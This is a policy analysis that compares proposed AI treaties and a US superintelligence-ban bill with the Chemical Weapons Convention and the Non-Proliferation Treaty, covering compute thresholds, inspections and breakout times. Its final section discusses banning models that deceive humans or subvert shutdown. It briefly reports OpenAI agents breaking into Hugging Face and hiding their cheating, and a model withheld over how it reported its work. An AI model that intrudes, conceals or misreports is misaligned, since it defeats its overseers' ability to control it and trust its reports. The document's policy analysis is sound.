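Article II of the Convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any precursor (an ingredient used to make one), unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Toxic chemicals are those that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through their action on life processes. The permitted purposes are law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and peaceful activities such as industry, farming and medicine.

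The rule also refers to types and quantities because intentions are easy to misstate. *Fundamental Provisions*, a page from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), explains that this objective test protects against abuse of the test of intent. A laboratory could plausibly need a few grams of sarin to test an antidote, but not five tonnes.

The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The full text, published by the OPCW as *Chemical Weapons Convention*, states that these "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, is on none of them, but a chlorine bomb is still a chemical weapon. Each state must make violations a crime for people on its territory and for its own nationals abroad, so a chemist can't escape prosecution by inventing a poison that the schedules omit.

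### What the schedules decide

The schedules sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains likely weapons with little or no civilian use, such as sarin, VX and ricin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities, many of them precursors of nerve agents. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

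The Verification Annex attaches quantities to each list. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and acquire at most one tonne a year, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. By comparison, Russia declared almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons after it joined. Most production must take place in a "single small-scale facility", which the government approves and where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. One other facility, for protective purposes, and approved research and medical sites may each make up to 10 kilograms a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare their production.

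For other chemicals, the Annex sets the amounts at which a site has to declare its activity and accept routine inspections, but no national limit.

| Chemicals | Declaration above (per year) | Inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
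| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes (30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes |

A factory that makes 20 tonnes of phosgene a year doesn't have to declare it. At 100 tonnes it does, and at 300 tonnes it must also admit inspectors. But if the first factory puts its 20 tonnes into artillery shells, it has made chemical weapons, even though it is below the threshold for a declaration.

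### Matching the tiers to AI

Miotti names the Convention among the treaties whose principles his 2023 draft incorporates, and the tiers of the MIRI agreement resemble the Convention's too.

| Convention | Closest AI rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on toxic chemicals held for a forbidden purpose | Ban on superintelligence at any training size | The AI ban depends mainly on ability |
| Schedule 1: one tonne per country, mostly from one small facility | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with exceptions | The MIRI agreement sets no maximum size for an exception |
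| Schedule 2: declaration and inspection above low thresholds | Licence band from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A chemical plant needs no international approval to operate |
| Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals: declaration by bulk producers | Runs below 10²² FLOP | Small AI runs need no declaration |

The Convention is a good model for combining a general ban with limits that inspectors can measure. Officials can inspect a plant making 300 tonnes of phosgene without proving hostile intent, and no plant can defend a weapons programme by showing that it stayed below a threshold. An AI regime could similarly use FLOP thresholds to decide who reports and who admits inspectors, while the ban applied to everyone.

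The general ban in the MIRI agreement, however, covers less than the Convention's. The Convention treats a nerve agent held for use in war as a chemical weapon even if no schedule lists it. A model trained with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP that unexpectedly learned to attack power grids, but fell well short of superintelligence, would probably not violate the MIRI agreement if its developer had used no prohibited method. ControlAI's four prohibitions are closer to the Convention because they cover dangerous abilities below superintelligence and apply to developers too small to need a licence.

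Schedule 1 could also be a model for writing better exceptions. It allows work on the most dangerous chemicals but limits the total amount, the size of the equipment and the number of sites. The MIRI carve-outs for runs above the cap could have similar limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP per run and a single approved site in each country. The Convention's small facility and MAGIC, the proposed international AI project, both concentrate dangerous work in one place, but the small facility makes modest amounts of known poisons, while MAGIC would eventually build the most capable models.

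The schedules set different quantity thresholds for different chemicals. The declaration threshold for BZ, for example, is 30,000 times lower than the one for phosgene. The MIRI thresholds use training computation as a proxy for both the size of an activity and its danger. A closer copy of the schedules would set different FLOP thresholds for different kinds of model. Developers would have to report much smaller training runs for a model trained on virology data than for a weather-forecasting model. Inspectors would then have to examine the data as well as the chips, and the MIRI agreement already allows them to do this for licensed runs.

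### Where the comparison fails

A chemist can usually learn how toxic a substance is from a small sample, and a larger batch is no more toxic per gram. Chemists can often predict toxicity from structure as well. The guidelines in the OPCW text allow officials to consider a chemical for Schedule 1 if its structure is closely related to that of a listed poison and they expect it to have comparable properties. Developers, by contrast, can learn an AI model's abilities only by testing it during or after training, and a small trial run may not reveal them.

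The Convention also treats unintended production as a minor problem. A plant that can't avoid making a Schedule 1 chemical as a by-product of lawful work doesn't count as a weapons factory, as long as the chemical is no more than 3% of the total product and the site is open to declaration and inspection. The chemical stays in the plant unless somebody removes it and uses it. But in AI, an unintended ability is one of the main dangers, because the system might act on it by itself.

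The schedules put lighter controls on chemicals with high civilian demand, an approach that would be perverse for AI. Phosgene has been used as a weapon, but it is on the list with the lightest controls because industry needs large amounts of it. The same principle would put the lightest controls on general-purpose models, since they are the most commercially useful. The hybrid proposals instead control general models more strictly than narrow ones. Chemists can largely separate poisons from useful products, but a model's ability to repair software also helps it attack software.

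Limits on quantity would also work less well for models than for chemicals. A tonne of sarin can kill a limited number of people, and making a second tonne takes more ingredients and time. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them almost for free, so limiting how many copies a developer may hold would do little once a single copy leaked.

The general purpose criterion might still suit systems below superintelligence. A model that finds flaws in software could be lawful for a company testing its own network and unlawful for one breaking into others. The amount of computation the company used would help show whether its stated purpose was true, as quantity does for chemicals. Testing one office network doesn't require a million hours of chip time. OpenAI's limits on who may use Astra for advanced cyber work resemble such a rule, although OpenAI wrote them itself. According to the proposals,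 the criterion can't work for superintelligence, because no purpose would make a system safe if nobody could control it.

### How the schedules change

Changing the articles of the Convention is very difficult. A majority of all member states must vote for an amendment, no state may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. The schedules have a shorter procedure:

1. A member state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
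2. The Executive Council, which has 41 members elected by region, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends adoption and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If a state objects, the Conference of all member states decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.
5. The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another date.

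One objection can therefore delay a change to the schedules but can't defeat it. Even if nobody objects, the waiting periods in steps 3 and 5 alone total nine months, unless the members choose an earlier date for the change to take effect.

A disputed addition to the schedules can take a long time, as happened with the Novichok nerve agents. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, and in March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of the agents to Schedule 1. In November 2019 the Conference agreed to add them, along with other agents that Russia had proposed. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the three countries made their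 proposal.

Poisoning the Skripals was illegal even before the agent was listed, because it was not a permitted purpose. The delay in listing affected declarations and inspections, but not the ban. The new entries also cover whole families of related molecules, so a chemist can't avoid the list by changing one small part of a listed agent.

A 20-month delay would do more harm to a compute cap. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, they would cut it about sixfold in 20 months, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow models as capable as those that needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. If they cut it tenfold each year, the reduction would be about 46-fold. The thirty-day emergency orders in the MIRI agreement would avoid only part of this delay.

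Scher and colleagues note the Convention's easier procedure for technical changes and suggest adding similar language to their draft. The vote that follows an objection would be more useful to copy. If all member states could vote on a lower cap and confirm it by two-thirds, neither of the two states with the most advanced AI could restore the old limit alone. The drafters would probably resist this, because they designed the agreement around those two states' consent.

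### The Convention's record

Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the Convention. The OPCW carried out more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries in its first seventeen years, according to the Denver Journal of International Law and Policy. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared weapons factories, most of which their owners have verifiably destroyed. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last that any member state had declared.

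Syria is the Convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up the stockpile it declared. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens more in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Inspectors had verified the removal of the declared chemicals, but a declaration doesn't show what a state has left out. Investigators also attributed chlorine attacks to the government. No schedule lists chlorine, so the declarations and routine inspections offered little protection against its use.

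The response depended on voting rules. In November 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to block the renewal of the joint team's mandate. No state has a veto in the Conference, and in June 2018 a two-thirds majority there gave the OPCW its own power to identify those responsible. In April 2021, four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack, the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights.

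The Chemical Weapons Convention has greatly reduced the world's chemical arsenals, but it has not prevented occasional violations that killed hundreds of people. That record would not be good enough for a ban on superintelligence if the treaty's drafters are right about the danger. For dangers short of superintelligence, such as models that help criminals break into banks, matching it would be a considerable achievement.

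### What the AI drafts borrow

The draft treaty that accompanied If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies takes its institutions and their names from the OPCW: a Conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The later MIRI agreement dropped the Conference.

Both MIRI drafts have a dispute procedure. In the later one, Scher and colleagues base it on three articles of the Convention. They shorten the deadline for answering another state's concern from ten days to five, since AI develops quickly, and require an acknowledgement within 36 hours. Under the Convention, a dissatisfied state can ask for a group of experts, then a special session of the Council, and can request a special session of the Conference if it has no satisfactory answer after 60 days. The parties can also agree to go to the International Court of Justice. The MIRI procedure ends with the Executive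 Council, where either power can block a remedy. The commentary mentions taking cases to the United Nations, but both countries have a veto in the Security Council. Miotti's earlier draft has only one sentence on disputes, under which the parties would consult and settle the matter peacefully.

The most important feature borrowed from the Convention is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that one state suspects. Any member state can request one in another, and the OPCW describes the procedure as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. The Director-General gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or beyond the Convention's scope. The requesting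 and inspected states do not take part in that decision. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and a state that abuses the procedure may have to pay some of the costs.

MIRI's agreement requires the Council to approve each inspection by consensus, after which inspectors get access within 24 hours. Suppose China suspects that the United States is hiding a data centre. The Convention's rules would let the inspection go ahead unless 31 of the 41 Council members voted to stop it, and the United States would have no vote. The earlier draft treaty that accompanied the book would require approval from a majority of a 15-member Council. MIRI's agreement would let the United States block the inspection. It also requires both states to approve the inspectors and limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year. Twenty inspections might be enough to check a few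 suspected large data centres, but not to search for hundreds of small clusters.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so even the stronger version is untested. Governments may have feared that the suspect would retaliate with its own request, or that an inspection that found nothing would clear the suspect. The possibility of an inspection may still deter cheating, but less so if the suspect can veto it. MIRI's draft could restore the Convention's rule by barring the accuser and the accused from the vote. The Council would have only two members, so if China asked to inspect an American site, nobody could vote to stop it.

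## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's peaceful-use bargain as a model

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good guide to writing a ban, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) deals more directly with why a state that could build a dangerous weapon would agree not to. NPT members give up the weapon and in exchange keep the peaceful technology. The MIRI agreement makes a similar offer with AI chips and existing models. But peaceful nuclear technology has helped several states towards a bomb, and permitted AI chips could likewise help a state build a banned system.

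### The exchange in the treaty's text

The NPT took effect in 1970 and divides its 191 parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party joins as a state without nuclear weapons.

Under Article II, the states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Under Article III, they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts their peaceful nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as they keep the promise in Article II, and commits the parties to exchanging equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament.

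One side of the exchange is firmer than the other. Inspectors can check whether a state is keeping its promise under Article II, but Article VI requires only negotiations, with no deadline. The right in Article IV is also vague. The treaty doesn't mention uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and Iran and the United States have argued for years about whether the right covers it.

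### How inspectors account for nuclear material

IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, start with a declaration. The state lists its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and the IAEA examines the design of each site. Inspectors then compare the operator's records with their own measurements, using a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

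A store that begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 90 kg. If inspectors find only 80 kg, either 10 kg is missing or a measurement is wrong.

The IAEA judges whether a gap matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount someone might be able to make a bomb with. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that is nearly ready for a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year, at over 1,400 facilities.

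Accounting works less well at large plants. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors measure it to within 1%, the possible error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting also cannot find material that a state never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

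The compute cap is the nearest AI equivalent of the significant quantity, but it lacks the same basis in physics, and compute is harder to measure. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A measurement error of 1% could hide 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times the cap. Inspectors couldn't rely on a count of operations at a large site, and would also need the cameras, slow cables and reruns of declared work that the MIRI agreement allows.

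### What members of an AI agreement would keep

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What members give up | Nuclear weapons, except for five states | Superintelligence and training above the cap, for all members |
| What inspectors watch | Nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons | Large chip clusters and licensed runs in every member state |
| What members keep | Peaceful nuclear technology | AI chips, existing models and licensed new ones |
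| What the leading states promise | Disarmament talks | Nothing equivalent |

Under Article I of the MIRI agreement, only members may own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. In their notes, Scher and colleagues call continued use of chips a positive incentive to join, and compare it to how IAEA inspections let states without nuclear weapons run reactors.

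Under Article VI's trade rules, the CTB tracks all sales of AI chips. It presumes approval when the buyer is in a member state and refusal when the buyer is not. Even a sale between members needs 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval before the chips move. Chipmaking machines have no presumption of approval. The Executive Council must agree to each transfer after considering whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues treat the machines more strictly because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. Nuclear suppliers similarly sell reactors more readily than enrichment plants.

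Outsiders could lose access to more than AI chips. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology as advanced, which includes the processors in modern smartphones. Members could sell such chips to outsiders only with the CTB's authorisation. A country that imports all its electronics would have a strong reason to join, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

### What the benefit is worth if the frontier is closed

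The NPT offered many governments a technology they didn't yet have. Most governments can already buy AI chips, subject to American export controls, and their citizens already use powerful models. Much of the benefit of the MIRI agreement is therefore that a country keeps what it has now. That can still be a good reason to sign, but the offer will feel more like a threat than a reward.

The threat is also incomplete. Under the draft, an outsider could still rent chips in a member's data centre, under CTB monitoring, or use models over the internet. Scher and colleagues mention banning both as a further step. Without that ban, a government that refused to join would lose control of its own hardware but keep many of AI's everyday benefits.

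A country can have excellent nuclear power without building a bomb. In AI, the banned system might also be a better product than the permitted ones, so members would give up some of the peaceful benefit along with the danger. The loss would be smaller in the early years, when firms would still be finding uses for existing models and could train new ones for medicine or driving, but it would grow if the ban lasted for decades.

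The United States and China would lose the most under the MIRI offer, because their companies lead the field. A country with no large AI developer would lose only the chance to buy better models later. Under the NPT, by contrast, the most powerful states kept nuclear weapons and asked others to do without them. This difference makes the MIRI offer fairer to smaller states but less attractive to the United States and China, which already have chips and so would not be induced to join by access to them. They would have to join out of fear of superintelligence or of each other.

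### Who would play the nuclear-weapon states

The MIRI agreement would allow no state a superintelligence, so it has no direct equivalent of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and China would also accept inspection of their own data centres, whereas the NPT doesn't require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. But they would have privileges other members lacked, including vetoes on the Executive Council, inspectors who must approve every licensed run, and access to all the information the CTB collects.

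They would also keep the strongest existing models, many of them trained with far more computation than the cap allows. A company in India or France could not train its own equivalent. It could adapt published models within the post-training limit, but the best American models are not public, and the draft does not oblige their owners to share them. India has long refused to join the NPT because it considers the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states discriminatory, and it could make a similar complaint about a cap that preserves other countries' lead.

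Preserving that lead would also give developers a reason to hurry. The draft treats any model created before the agreement takes effect as an existing one, so companies could spend the negotiations training the largest models they could afford. The NPT avoided this by using a cutoff date that had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. An AI agreement could do the same by applying the cap to every model trained after negotiations began.

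Article VI of the NPT was supposed to make the inequality temporary. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, and the last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026. Other members could rely on a promise by the AI powers to share their models or widen the Council only if it included dates.

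### India and North Korea

India built its first bomb using a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States to run it, both supplied on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and exploded a device in May 1974, calling the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had never joined the NPT, so it did not breach Article II. Supplier countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten export controls.

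In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction, which allowed civil nuclear trade with a country that had nuclear weapons and had never signed the treaty. A rule against selling to outsiders is hard to maintain when the outsider is a large market or a useful ally. The MIRI agreement has only a presumption against such sales, and the CTB could approve one if neither the United States nor China objected.

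North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Inspections began in 1992, and the IAEA soon found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match the evidence. When the agency asked to inspect two suspect sites, North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Article X lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In January 2003, North Korea declared that it needed only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a bomb in 2006, using plutonium from a reactor that it had run as a member.

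Unlike the NPT, the MIRI agreement requires a departing state to give up equipment it acquired as a member. The limited life of chips would help to enforce this against most countries. North Korea could keep running an old reactor for decades, but a country without chip factories that left the MIRI agreement would find its hardware outdated within a few years.

### Iran and the work that permitted enrichment saves

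Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Power reactors usually need 3–5%, and weapons about 90%. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done by the time it reaches 5%. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Enrichment removes the others, and most of them have to be removed in the early stages.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work. To make one kilogram of uranium at concentration p, a plant takes in F kilograms of natural uranium at concentration n and discards F − 1 kilograms of waste at concentration w:

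F = (p − w) ÷ (n − w)

work = V(p) + (F − 1) × V(w) − F × V(n), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The table applies the formula with waste at 0.3% uranium-235 and compares the work needed per kilogram of uranium-235 in the product with the work needed at 90% enrichment.

| Uranium-235 | Atoms left from 1,000 | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 191 | 59% |
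| 20% | 35 | 89% |
| 60% | 12 | 97% |
| 90% | 8 | 100% |

Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67% and limited the size of its stock, to keep it about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium at 60% on 13 June 2025 (Libnanews, *Iran*, 2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

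Nobody outside Iran now knows where all of it is. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that June, the United States joined in, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. More attacks followed in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) notes that China and Russia voted against the referral and would probably veto new sanctions.

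On 13 November, the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station. Five days later its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the agency could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful and had been unable to track the uranium for about 18 months. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) adds that Iran refuses access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and its other conditions are met. None of this proves diversion, and Iran denies that it wants a bomb.

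Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for the military action their agreement would permit as a last resort. The strikes damaged Iran's plants, and in October Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild them, but the IAEA lost track of the uranium. An attack on a data centre might have a similar result, because it would destroy the chips but the model weights could be on a few disks elsewhere.

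### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT meet every five years to review it, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without one, as did the conferences of 2015 and 2022. The chair, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, prepared four drafts but did not put the last one up for a decision. Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) quotes him as calling a sentence that said Iran could never seek nuclear weapons "a very important reason" for the failure.

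He had already removed much of the text to win support. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the cuts included criticism of states expanding their arsenals, a call for a new US-Russia treaty, and all mention of North Korea. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers that if they neglected disarmament, they should not assume other states would keep their side of the bargain.

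The treaty's obligations remain in force, and its record is better than its conferences suggest. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. No state that joined without nuclear weapons has tested one while still a member.

A failed conference would matter less under the MIRI agreement, since the Executive Council could change the rules without one. But a member with a grievance would also have less influence, because it could not hold up a decision as Iran and the United States did in New York.

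### How quickly a state could break out with permitted chips

Breakout is a rush from permitted activity to a forbidden weapon before others can intervene. The time it takes with uranium depends mainly on the size of the stock and the number of centrifuges, while with AI it would depend heavily on chips. The table uses the speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Size of run | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
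|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the cap) | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32 years | 4 months |

Exceeding the cap would not by itself produce superintelligence, but the table shows that a large data centre would leave little time for diplomacy. In the five days a state has to answer another's concern, 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

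Licensed training would save a government less work towards a banned system than permitted enrichment saves towards a bomb. A run at the cap is a tenth the size of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, while enriching uranium to 3.67% takes more than half the work of reaching weapons grade. Licensed runs would mainly keep engineers in practice and their software in working order. Existing large models are the closer equivalent of Iran's uranium stock. A government that expelled its inspectors could train one of these models far beyond the post-training limit without repeating the original run.

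Inspectors stationed at the site would still notice the breach immediately, and the government's engineers might have to replace the slow cables. Unless scale alone were enough, the engineers would also need better methods than those on the whitelist. These obstacles might add weeks, or perhaps months if the cables were hard to obtain, but probably not the year that the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed for.

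### Why the drafters would keep the chips

Destroying the world's AI chips and closing the factories would make breakout much slower. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary industry, and others would probably notice. They chose not to propose this because they think inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They think the extra warning time is not clearly worth that loss. They also expect a more permissive agreement to be easier to accept.

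The draft would have owners switch off clusters that inspectors can't verify. It would also let the Executive Council restrict how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that members can replace old chips and expand modestly without stockpiling chips for a breakout.

These measures depend on governments acting quickly when someone breaks the rules, and Scher and colleagues are optimistic only if governments have the political will to do so. The nuclear cases are discouraging. Sanctions on North Korea came after its bomb test, and the Security Council is divided over Iran. Governments might act faster if they believed that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, but some might doubt the danger or expect to control the system themselves.

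Requiring chips to be in declared facilities makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, destroy, but it also gathers them where a government could most easily use them for a forbidden run. A limit on the size of each site would help. With 1,000 H100s at each site and only slow connections between sites, a run at the cap would take 12 days instead of three hours, but inspectors would have a hundred times as many sites to watch.

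## National bills that join a ban to licensing

A legislature can ban superintelligence in its own country without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026, members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament introduced bills to do so. The American bill comes close to a full hybrid regime because it combines the ban with a pause, licences and a list of forbidden abilities.

### The order of steps in the Sanders–Casar bill

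The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt work on weaker but still advanced systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House version counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new federal department would adjust that threshold every year. The threshold is ten times the MIRI cap, but after the pause a company could train a model of any size with the department's permission.

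Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe a sequence of five steps:

1. The pause starts at once. Nobody may train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that is not yet on the market.
2. The government sets up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, which writes safety rules with advice from a scientific board.
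3. The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has set its rules.
4. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI must obtain a federal charter and submit its plans before development.
5. The department decides whether each model may go on public release.

Charter holders would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Barrett. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

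The penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting without a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its charter and forfeit its technology. To show recklessness, prosecutors would have to prove only that the person ignored a serious risk of doing something the bill forbids, not that anyone meant to build superintelligence.

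A company halfway through a run of 10²⁶ FLOP when the bill becomes law would have to stop. A rule that limited only the size of new runs would let it finish the model with a small amount of fine-tuning, but the bill would not. The word "modify" also creates a problem for models already on sale. If users found a new way to make one write malware, the developer could not retrain it to refuse. The developer might still add a separate filter, if the law did not treat the filter as part of the system.

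The same rule would bind people who adapt published models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights have been public since 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a university that fine-tuned its own copy would violate the pause. DeepSeek-V3 took little enough computation to train that the pause would not cover it.

### If nobody staffs the department

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary gives no deadline for ending the pause. Congress has to fund the department, the president has to nominate its head, and the Senate has to confirm the nominee. If any of them failed to act, the pause, which the sponsors call temporary, could last indefinitely.

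The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too many vacancies to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. New departments can open quickly, as the Department of Homeland Security did in March 2003, about three months after Congress created it, but it absorbed existing agencies. A department for AI would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay far more.

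A president who wanted AI to advance would have a reason to fill the posts quickly, choose a friendly secretary and accept lenient rules, since that would end the pause. One who opposed AI could prolong the pause by doing nothing, without another vote in Congress. Companies could ask a court to order a department to finish unreasonably delayed rules, but no court could make the president nominate a secretary.

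A president could also leave the pause on the books but decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. President Trump told the Justice Department in January 2025 not to enforce the law, and Apple and Google put the app back in their stores within weeks. An AI executive might be more cautious, because federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges and could do so under the next president.

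Meanwhile the pause would weaken. With no secretary to adjust it, the threshold would stay at 10²⁵ operations while methods improved, and smaller runs would continue with no regulator to inspect them.

"Fully staffed" is a poor condition for ending the pause, since large agencies almost always have vacancies. A better rule would end the pause once the Senate had confirmed a secretary and the department had published its rules and hired a stated number of inspectors. A deadline would prevent an endless pause, but it would give opponents of regulation a reason to stall until the pause expired with no rules in place.

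### Whether the ban on deceptive models covers systems in use

Casar has highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify a system's own functions. When the sponsors first announced the bill, they put part of this ban in the main prohibition. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, named systems able to subvert shutdown commands alongside superintelligence itself.

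The pause forbids only the deployment of unreleased systems, so it does not affect those already on the market. The sponsors' summaries give no such exemption from the ban on dangerous abilities, so which systems that ban covers depends on what "deceive" means.

Any chatbot has the capacity to deceive, for example by writing a convincing fraudulent email or bluffing at poker. If that capacity is enough for a model to be banned, the ban covers ChatGPT and every rival, and Casar's promise that nobody would take ChatGPT away is wrong. Barrett reports a narrower ban on models that *try* to deceive people. That would leave out a model that lies only when a user asks for fiction, but it might include some commercial models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work to users.

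A court could use the phrase "superintelligence precursor" to narrow the ban further, to deception that helps a system escape its supervisors. The sponsors' examples, such as subverting shutdown commands, support this interpretation. It would fit Casar's promise, but inspectors would then have to establish why a model had given a false answer.

The remedy for a released model is also uncertain. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but removal usually requires further training, which the pause forbids for advanced systems. Nobody could supervise the removal until the department existed. The bill needs an exception for repairs that an official has approved, and an interim official to approve them.

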